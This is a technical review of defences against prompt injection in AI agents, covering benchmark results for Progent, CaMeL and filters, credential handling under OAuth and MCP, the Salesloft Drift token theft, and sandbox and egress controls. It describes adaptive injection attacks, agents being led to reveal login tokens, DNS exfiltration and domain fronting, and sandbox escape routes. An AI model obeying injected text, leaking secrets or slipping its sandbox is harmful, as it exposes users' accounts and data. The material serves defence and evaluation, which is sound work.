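Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and other applications that an agent's tool calls can change. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a different account. The researchers paired every task with every goal in the same setting. For office work, Slack, travel and banking, this gives

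40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

A later version has 949, because it has more attack goals for office work.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the applications to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money reached the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met. Utility is the share of tasks completed with no attack present. Utility under attack counts the cases in which the agent finished the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate means little without utility, because an agent that does nothing would score zero.

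AgentDojo's standard attack is a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence against any one attack, and they designed the benchmark so that others could add adaptive ones. Many later papers still relied on the standard attack. A filter can pass this test by recognising the attack's wording, and a new model may have learned in training to ignore it.

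He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on model-level defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the defences' worst results averaged 21.7% against fixed attacks and 41.8% against adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 especially vulnerable cases, which may explain part of the increase. They left designs such as CaMeL out of the comparison.

### Adaptive attacks on Progent and CaMeL

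An attacker could try to persuade the language model that writes Progent's policy to allow a harmful action. Progent's designers tried this themselves with GPT-4o, and their attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used Progent's default settings, which let the policy grow during a task. The sample was the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, paired with every attack goal. These are averages over three runs:

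| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The office tasks don't measure Progent's effect, because the small model ignored the injections in them even without a defence. Without these tasks, the average attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

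The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because its wording was aimed at the policy writer and was less forceful towards the agent. The low figure may therefore partly reflect a weak attack. The attack used a single handwritten template, and the researchers did not try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls the policy already allowed. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds similar security tools.

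Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an attacker that learns from its results. A language model looks at how often each earlier attempt succeeded, guesses why, and writes a new one. It gets six rounds for each target and never sees the defence or the agent's reasoning. The researchers tested ten defences with five models on 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, Slack and travel. They had GPT-4o write Progent's policies, and they ran CaMeL with its designers' own code and policies. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

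| Defence | Type | Utility, no attack | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompting | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
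| DRIFT | Plan checked partly by a model | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | External policy | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | External policy | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | External policy | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the standard attack but failed more than a quarter of the time against the adaptive one. Progent, ROPE and CaMeL did no worse when the attacker adapted. These results are more informative than comparing Progent's figures with those of Nasr and colleagues, because every defence here faced the same attacker on the same tasks.

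In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers required it to produce new text, but a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so Progent's true figure in this test is at least 8.2%. The attacker also practised against a version of Progent whose policy writer was cheaper than the one in the final test, which may have made Progent look stronger. Ma and colleagues, several of whom also designed ROPE, ran each test once and reported no margins of error.

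The balance between security and utility varied widely from one model to another. Each cell below gives the adaptive attack's success rate, followed by utility with no attack:

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% / 66.7% | 7.7% / 63.2% | 0.0% / 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% / 63.2% | 3.6% / 57.9% | 0.3% / 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% / 89.5% | 4.6% / 78.9% | 0.5% / 38.6% |
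| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 73.7% | 1.8% / 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% / 70.2% | 0.5% / 63.2% | 0.5% / 40.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, Progent lowered the attack success rate by 45 percentage points and utility by less than four. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered attack success by about one point and utility by seven, while CaMeL lowered attack success by the same amount and utility by 30. This attacker had only six rounds, and a stronger one may succeed where a weaker one failed, as happened with Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests. The small reduction with Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore doesn't show that a resistant model can do without an external policy.

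The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were all in the travel setting. Some may be false alarms, like the hotel-review case in CaMeL's original tests.

### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. For example, a clerk can ask the invoice assistant to pay Birch $900, to pay Birch's latest invoice, or to follow the instructions in suppliers' emails. With GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 31.1% when the user named the action but left details open, and 54.2% when the user left the action itself open.

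A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction. When the user has told the agent to rely on a document, the attacker can write text that resembles an ordinary document. In one run, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had altered. The PIGuard filter did not flag the bill, and the agent paid the attacker. The invoice company's supplier-register rule would have blocked that payment.

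Progent was less affected because, for many open-ended requests, it permitted only tools that read data. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, adaptive attacks still got past it in five of the 24 open-ended cases (20.8%) and in fewer than 4% of the others. There were only 24 open-ended cases because only four of the tasks tested were open-ended.

### Useful work blocked along with the attacks

AgentDojo's tasks may also make external policies look more practical than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues' figures for FIDES, which use a different definition, imply about 20. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks, which cover shopping, software projects and daily life, all require such changes. Each also contains a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking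 the shopper to log in. The average task takes seven steps with 33 tools available, compared with between three and four steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

These are the results for two models under AgentDojo's standard attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o: utility, no attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility, no attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
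| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score is meaningless here because the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL writing its whole program before seeing any results. Progent can revise its policy, but with so many tools the policy writer's mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. When Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacker on the same benchmark, Progent again left utility below 7% with both models they tried.

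The policies may look worse on the benchmark than they would in practice, for two reasons. The researchers told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although requesting approval is a common way to handle a blocked action. CaMeL also needs policies written for each new set of tools, and Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests because of the work this would take. A company that uses the same tools every day could justify that work more easily than a researcher with a temporary benchmark.

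Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, found a similar trade-off with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They took 40 office cases from AgentDojo in which the original injection had failed against the undefended model. They had a language model rewrite each case so that the injection was related to the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of the agent's actions rather than the choice of tool. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded without a defence, and one (2.5%) succeeded with CaMeL. With CaMeL, the agent completed 27.5% of the users' tasks.

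PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions, let through three of the 40 attacks and kept utility at 90%. The difference between one success and three is too small to separate the defences, so PromptArmor would probably be the better choice on these figures alone. But nobody had revised the attacks to defeat either defence, and adaptive attackers have usually found ways past filters. Chang and colleagues designed the cases to fill gaps in existing benchmarks, so the results show that a new kind of attack can expose weaknesses, but they don't measure how a determined attacker would fare.

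### Rules for a shell

All the benchmarks so far give the agent separate tools for separate jobs, such as one for sending email and another for making payments. But programming agents often have a shell, which runs any command the agent types. The shell can edit a file, install a package or send data to a website, so permission to use it does very little to limit what the agent can do.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents of this kind on 40 programming and administration tasks. Progent and CaMeL don't fit such an agent directly, so the researchers adapted them. Their version of Progent broke each command into parts and checked these against a list derived from the task. Their CaMeL-style control had a fixed policy based only on the user's request, but not CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model. They ran each version on 200 combinations of task and attack per model:

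| Model | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent | Utility: no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
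| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither control clearly reduced attack success for any model. The only difference larger than the margins of error was an increase in attack success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. In the main INFUSE tests, a spending limit cut many of Sonnet's runs short and made it look safer than it was. If the same happened in the undefended runs here, part of the increase may not be real.

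The way INFUSE counts attacks may also hide some of the benefit of external policies. A language model labeled a run compromised if the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, even if the attack failed. An external policy is meant to block harmful commands, not to keep the agent from trying them, so a blocked attempt could still count as a success for the attacker. The model also made errors in the other direction, missing 40% of the runs that people considered compromised in a sample they checked.

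Even with a better measure, many of these attacks would be hard to block. Some asked for small edits to project files, such as changing a version number, that a programming task may legitimately require. To block only the attacks, a rule would need information about which change the user wanted, and the command alone doesn't contain it. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, did reduce attack success in this setting, from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL.

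The researchers also replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which have more structured tools, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some drop was likely because they replayed only attacks that had already worked. The result still suggests that success rates from one harness do not carry over to another.

### How good the policy is

Several of these results depend as much on the person or model that wrote the policy as on the code that enforces it. Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's policies but kept its two-model design. With the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category then succeeded, compared with none when the policies were on.

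*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compares ideal policies with ones that a language model selected, using an adaptive attacker who knew about the defence. The agents ran on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. With the ideal policies, no attack succeeded in any of the four AgentDojo settings. With the model-selected policies, the attacker succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios and none in the other three settings. The invoice company can least tolerate that 10% in payments, which are also where a person can most easily write the rule.

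A correct policy can still rest on a false assumption. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines groups of agents that pass work to one another. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but an agent in the middle of a chain receives its request from another agent, and that request may contain text from an attacker's document. In the paper's example, an email agent's planner reads an injected instruction in such a request and sends private information to the attacker. If the invoice company used one agent to read invoices and another to pay them, the paying agent would have to treat the reading agent's messages as untrusted.

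### The missing test on a frontier model

The evidence supports using external policies for agents with structured tools. Progent, ROPE and CaMeL kept attack success low against an attacker who substantially weakened several filters, and Progent's result agrees with a separate test on another model. These results don't justify assuming similar figures for agents that use a shell, or for policies written by a weak model. The loss of utility also varies between tests. CaMeL reduced utility by seven percentage points in its designers' test with OpenAI's o3, by 25 to 51 points in AutoDojo, and to zero in AgentDyn.

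None of these tests combines a strong adaptive attacker, an external policy and one of the leading models of late 2026. AutoDojo included a larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but only undefended and with PIGuard, where the adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.2% of cases. Chang and colleagues tested a recent model but did not use an adaptive attacker.

Other groups have attacked stronger models that had no external policy. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 945 contests in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves. The attacker won 11.4% of them, and the models had different weaknesses. In repeated tests, Opus revealed a secret from its session in 30 of 60 contests but never accepted a false claim of authority. Gemini revealed the secret in three and accepted the false claim in 26.

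*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) described a group of agents that share notes as they search for successful injections. The agents found ways to attack four versions of Gemini, but the researchers had switched off the defences that Google places outside the model. More capable models were also better at working together as attackers, so a policy that holds this year may face stronger attackers next year.

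Narisetty and colleagues say a proper test would involve an attacker who knows the policy and tries to forge the origin of data, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, and learn secrets from what the policy blocks. The testers would report attack success, utility, running costs and how often the system asks for approval. Next, Narisetty and colleagues most want to try an attack that uses only permitted calls.

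## Credentials for agents' tools, 2025 to 2026

The company's bank doesn't know about the external policy and accepts any request with a valid credential. A thief who copies the invoice assistant's credential can send payment orders straight to the bank, whatever the supplier register contains. So the company also has to limit what each credential can do, how long it works and who can read it.

### API keys, tokens and scopes

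An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service. As with a password, anyone who has the key can use it. A key often gives access to everything the service offers and may work for years. Using an API key is also the quickest way to get an agent running. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

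OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The user signs in to an authorisation server and approves the access, and the server issues the program an access token to send with its requests. A scope is a named permission attached to the token, such as "read contracts" or "create payments". The token can have an expiry time and an audience, which is the service meant to accept it. Some programs also get a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets them get new access tokens without asking the user again.

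Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. Newer methods such as DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) tie a token to a private key, which the program uses to sign each request. Someone who finds such a token in a log can't use it without the private key.

### Whose rights the agent uses

Suppose an accounts trainee is allowed to view invoices but not pay them. If the invoice assistant has its own account with full payment rights, the trainee can ask it to pay a bill. The bank checks the assistant's permissions, not the trainee's, and sends the money. The assistant is then a confused deputy, even though nobody stole anything or injected a prompt.

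The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example. An organisation lets an agent write to files across company devices so it can install updates. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this.

Giving the assistant the clerk's password would limit it to the clerk's rights, but the bank could no longer tell the two apart. A delegated token identifies both:

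| How the assistant gets access | What the bank checks | Who made the payment, according to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Its own broad account | Whether the assistant may pay | The assistant |
| The clerk's password | Whether the clerk may pay | The clerk |
| A delegated token | Whether the clerk may pay, and whether the assistant may do so for the clerk | The assistant, on behalf of the clerk |

The user's full rights can still be far too broad. If a director asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, a hostile email shouldn't gain the director's power to approve any payment. The permissions for a task should therefore be only those that the user, the agent and the token have in common:

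permitted actions = rights(user) ∩ rights(agent) ∩ scopes(token).

No user is present during an overnight job, so the assistant may need its own access rights. The company can give that job a separate identity with permission, for example, to match invoices to contracts but not to pay them.

### One payment, from sign-in to expiry

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, show how existing standards can fit together for agents. Applied to the invoice assistant, with a broker added, the process could work like this:

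1. The clerk signs in to the authorisation server with a passkey, which resists phishing, and approves a payment of up to $900 to Birch.
2. The assistant proves its own identity with a short-lived certificate. Before issuing the certificate, the company's systems check that the expected software is running in the expected place.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for this payment.
4. A broker, a small program outside the assistant's sandbox, holds the token. The model writes a tool call with the payee and amount. If the external policy allows the call, the broker attaches the token and sends the request to the payment service.
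5. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It also checks that the clerk and the assistant still have permission to make this payment.
6. The token expires a few minutes later.

The token might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The clerk |
| Agent | Invoice assistant |
| Audience | Payment service |
| Scope | Create a payment |
| Details | Birch's registered account, at most $900 |
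| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |

A scope such as "create a payment" can't specify a payee or a limit, so adding them requires an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. If the bank accepts only an API key, the company can run its own payment service, which checks the token and uses the bank's key without sharing it.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could make it reveal them. They don't prescribe a broker, but other designs include one. For example, Project Navi LLC proposed to NIST that an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out actions should each run in a separate container.

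The broker must attach the token only to requests for the payment service, or an injected instruction could make it send the token to an attacker. The sandbox's network limits must also stop the assistant from bypassing the broker. Like the external policy, the broker can't verify whether Birch's bill is genuine.

The access token is still at risk after it reaches the service, which may consist of several programs that pass requests to one another. If they pass the token along too, an attacker might find it in a log or crash report and use it for a different payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and doesn't work if someone changes the amount.

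### Secrets that a model can read

Many agents have no broker and keep their secrets in files they can open, so those secrets are safe only as long as the model refuses to reveal them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests of such refusals at Okta, which sells identity-management software. The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and run commands.

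In one scenario, an attacker had taken over the chat account through which a user controlled the agent. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted that sending a login token over the chat would be unsafe and displayed it only on the user's computer. The attacker then reset the agent, erasing its memory of what it had done, and obtained the token through an indirect request. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token and immediately warned that the user should revoke it. A third agent, running on a model without the usual safety restrictions, was only supposed to fill in a web form but put all its stored passwords and keys into the email field.

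These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often agents leak secrets. Kirk and Daly also found that Claude models often recognised suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. But an agent that refuses one request can still read the secret, and by the next request it may have lost the context that made it cautious. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said attackers have to work "long and slow", but a single success is enough to expose a secret.

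With a broker, the agent would have had no token to reveal. The attacker could still have told the agent to use its connected accounts, so those connections need narrow permissions too.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

An attacker can also steal an agent's tokens without involving the model. Many customers had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept their business records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

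According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

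The tokens were valid, so the intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that by connecting Drift, each customer made its Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud. Most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. The intruder had already searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys, and any it found could still be used after Drift's tokens were revoked. Salesloft initially indicated that only customers using the Salesforce connection were affected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

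Short-lived access tokens alone would have given limited protection, because the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens. Narrower scopes could have reduced the loss. If a customer needed Drift only to add new sales contacts, its token didn't need to allow exports of old support cases. Tying tokens to private keys would have helped only if the intruder couldn't also reach the keys.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

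The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The latest version of the standard, released on 28 July 2026, has stricter rules for authorisation over the internet.

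Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. Suppose the invoice assistant uses an outside firm's server to convert PDFs and a separate server for payments. Naming the server in each token prevents the PDF firm from making payments with the token it receives, which it could try to do if the payment server accepted every token from the company's authorisation server.

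Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to obtain a separate token and forbids it to pass on the one it received. If the PDF server sent the assistant's token to a storage provider, someone who stole it there could impersonate the assistant to the PDF server.

User consent matters most when an MCP server acts as a proxy for a third-party service. The service may identify the proxy by one fixed ID, whichever client is using it. If a user has already approved the proxy, the service might not require approval again when an attacker's client connects through it. The proxy must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it contacts the service.

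The new version also guards against a malicious authorisation server that tries to collect a login code issued by an honest one. The client records which server it expects a reply from and rejects a reply that names a different one. Servers don't yet have to include their name in the reply, though a later version should require it.

Implementers still have many decisions to make:

| Subject | Position in the July 2026 version |
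|---|---|
| Authorisation as a whole | Optional |
| Tools that run as local programs | These rules don't apply, and the tools take credentials from their environment |
| Tying a token to one server | Clients must request it and servers must check it, but the authorisation server may not support it |
| Token lifetime | Short lifetimes recommended |
| Scopes | Clients should request as few as possible, and each server's developer defines them |
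| Design of the authorisation server | Left to the implementer |

The exception for local tools matters because people who run agents on their own computers often store long-lived keys in files. Even when a server follows every rule, an agent with a valid token can still choose the wrong action.

### Passing authority to another agent

Suppose the invoice assistant asks a separate payments agent to pay Birch. If the payments agent uses its own broad account, the confused deputy problem has only moved to the second agent. If the assistant forwards its own token, the payments agent can do everything that token allows, and its actions will be logged as the assistant's.

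OAuth's token exchange offers a better method. The payments agent presents the token it received to the authorisation server and gets a new one for the payment service. The new token should never allow more than the old one:

scopes(new token) ⊆ scopes(old token).

An approval for one $900 payment should keep the same payee and limit however many agents handle the task. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this, so the company has to make it a rule on the authorisation server.

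In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) points out that these relationships may cross organisational boundaries. If Birch runs its own agent and authorisation server, Birch's server won't accept the invoice company's token directly. Under Kasselman and colleagues' proposal, the assistant exchanges that token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to Birch's server, which determines what access to give.

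### Revoking access

How quickly a company can revoke a token depends on how services check it. Some tokens contain a signature and all the information a service needs to check them by itself. This is fast, but a revoked token may keep working until it expires. For other tokens, the service checks with the authorisation server that the token is still valid. This lets it reject a revoked token immediately, but payments stop if the authorisation server is down.

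A self-contained token stolen at a random point in its life has on average half its lifetime left, which is two and a half minutes for a five-minute token and six months for a one-year token. A short lifetime therefore removes much of the need for revocation, unless the thief also has a refresh token and can keep getting new access tokens.

Authorisation servers can also send services a signal when, for example, a clerk leaves the company. Kasselman and colleagues would require services that receive such a signal to stop relying on old tokens and cached decisions. But subscribing is optional, so the company has to find out which of its services subscribe. An API key may have no expiry date and no such signal, and an unrevoked key was involved in the 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, a software package for connecting programs to AI models.

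### The cost of narrow permissions

MCP lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when it needs them. If an invoice assistant that can read payment records tries to create a payment, the server rejects the request and lists the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token that combines the old and new scopes, so the assistant's permissions can accumulate over a long session. Each token works on only one server, so these permissions don't extend to others.

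Each request for more access may also interrupt the clerk. If the company has 40 invoices a week and asks for approval of each token, the clerk gets 40 prompts a week. NIST compares the danger to attacks in which criminals send so many login requests that the victim eventually approves one. The company could instead show the clerk a list of the 40 payees and amounts and ask for one approval. The authorisation server would then issue a short-lived token for each payment on the list.

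According to Kasselman and colleagues, the authorisation server has to confirm and record the clerk's approval, so clicking "allow" in the assistant's own window isn't enough. The server could confirm the approval by sending a request to the clerk's phone.

An extension to the Model Context Protocol lets administrators grant access to tools through the company's sign-in system, so employees don't have to approve each one. This saves time, but if an administrator grants a group too much access, every employee in the group gets it.

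### Standards work at NIST and the IETF

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle delegation, revoke keys, and apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The project would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out unknown agents from elsewhere, which are harder to manage. A shop, for example, may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

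The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session that described the demonstration as still planned. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, provides a summary of the comments and links to an online resource hub. NIST has not yet published the practice guide it intends to produce.

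Kasselman and colleagues' Internet-Draft has six authors, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on software identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's record. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is still a long way from being a standard. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), another Internet-Draft, adds detailed policy rules and a record of what the user confirmed.

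Kasselman and colleagues leave out one of the hardest steps, working out what permissions a request implies. When a clerk asks the assistant to "pay this week's bills", a person or program must turn those words into a list of payees and limits before the authorisation server can issue a suitable token. A language model could make the same mistakes in writing this list as in writing Progent's policies, and the token would still be valid.

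## Sandboxes and outbound network limits, 2024 to 2026

Suppose the invoice assistant writes a program to add up the figures in a supplier's spreadsheet. An external policy can check the tool call that starts the program, but not everything the program does. If a hostile email influenced the code, the program could read other files on the computer or send them to a stranger without another tool call. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network the program can reach. Egress control limits what data can leave the sandbox and where it can go.

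### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

A program opens files and network connections by sending requests, called system calls, to the kernel at the centre of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel a hostile program can still reach:

| Method | What it does | What the program shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel, so a kernel flaw may let the program escape |
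| System-call filter, such as seccomp | Refuses system calls the program doesn't need | The kernel, for the calls that remain |
| gVisor | Sends system calls to a separate program that imitates a kernel | The real kernel, through far fewer calls |
| Virtual machine | Runs a whole operating system with its own kernel | The hardware, and the hypervisor that divides it between machines |

A program in a sandbox can also reach whatever the owner connects to the sandbox. For example, if the owner gives a virtual machine write access to a folder, a program running in that machine can delete or corrupt the folder's files.

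Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three products, each isolated in a different way. The chat service runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which works on a programmer's computer, can confine shell commands with operating system tools. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so it runs commands in a virtual machine.

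Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also blocked the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards.

### A sandbox for the invoice assistant

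The company could give each task a sandbox with these limits:

```
files      read this week's invoices; write to one output folder
secrets    none
network    no direct connection
proxy      permits only the company's cloud storage service
lookups    done by the proxy, for permitted names only
lifetime   deleted when the task ends
```

The first line stops a hostile program from reaching the directors' salary file. Claude Code's defaults are looser. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a few other places, but it can read almost the whole computer, including stored credentials unless the user blocks access to them.

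Even one writable folder can be dangerous, because if a program can change a settings file or start-up script there, another program may later run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to many such files inside the project folder. The sandbox also has to follow symbolic links (shortcuts to other files) before it checks a path, since a link in the output folder could lead to a file elsewhere.

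Programmers often put secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk, but any other code in the same environment can print them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that in the cloud version of Codex, set-up scripts can use the secrets, but the system removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can instead give a command a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox, acting as a credential broker, replaces the placeholder with the real value on requests to permitted services.

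Codex also starts with the network off. E2B, a commercial sandbox for agents, instead provides internet access unless the developer disables it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why file and network limits depend on each other. A program with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and a program with unrestricted file access can alter the system to get network access.

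The proxy should be the only route to the network, because a hostile program will bypass it if it can. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a separate network space whose only connection is through the proxy. By default, the proxy checks the requested hostname but doesn't decrypt the traffic. This allows domain fronting, in which a program shows the proxy a permitted hostname but names a different site inside the encrypted request. This works when one hosting company serves both sites, and the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to detect it.

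Name lookups need a separate control. Before connecting to a site, a program usually looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS). If an attacker runs the DNS server for a domain, a program can send the attacker a stolen password by looking up a name in that domain that begins with the password, even if the sandbox blocks the connection itself. BeyondTrust (2026) found that an AWS sandbox for AI-written code allowed such lookups in a mode AWS had advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". AWS had closed this route by late April.

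The proxy must also check the address that each permitted name resolves to, because it could be a private one, such as the address of the service that gives a cloud server its credentials. Codex's proxy blocks names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI warns that this only reduces the risk, because a hostile DNS server can change its answer between the check and the connection. To prevent that completely, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it had checked.

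Deleting the sandbox after each invoice removes any malicious program that the invoice left behind. The output folder, memory files and saved project settings survive, so the harness has to treat their contents as untrusted.

### Code that runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. If a missing component stops the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs the commands without it, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, and a standing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. An administrator can turn off both behaviours. To confine every tool, the company would have to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

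Code can also run before the user has agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this happening in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project containing a settings file that an attacker had written. Claude Code read the file during start-up and ran a command from it before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Claude Code now loads such files only after the user has answered.

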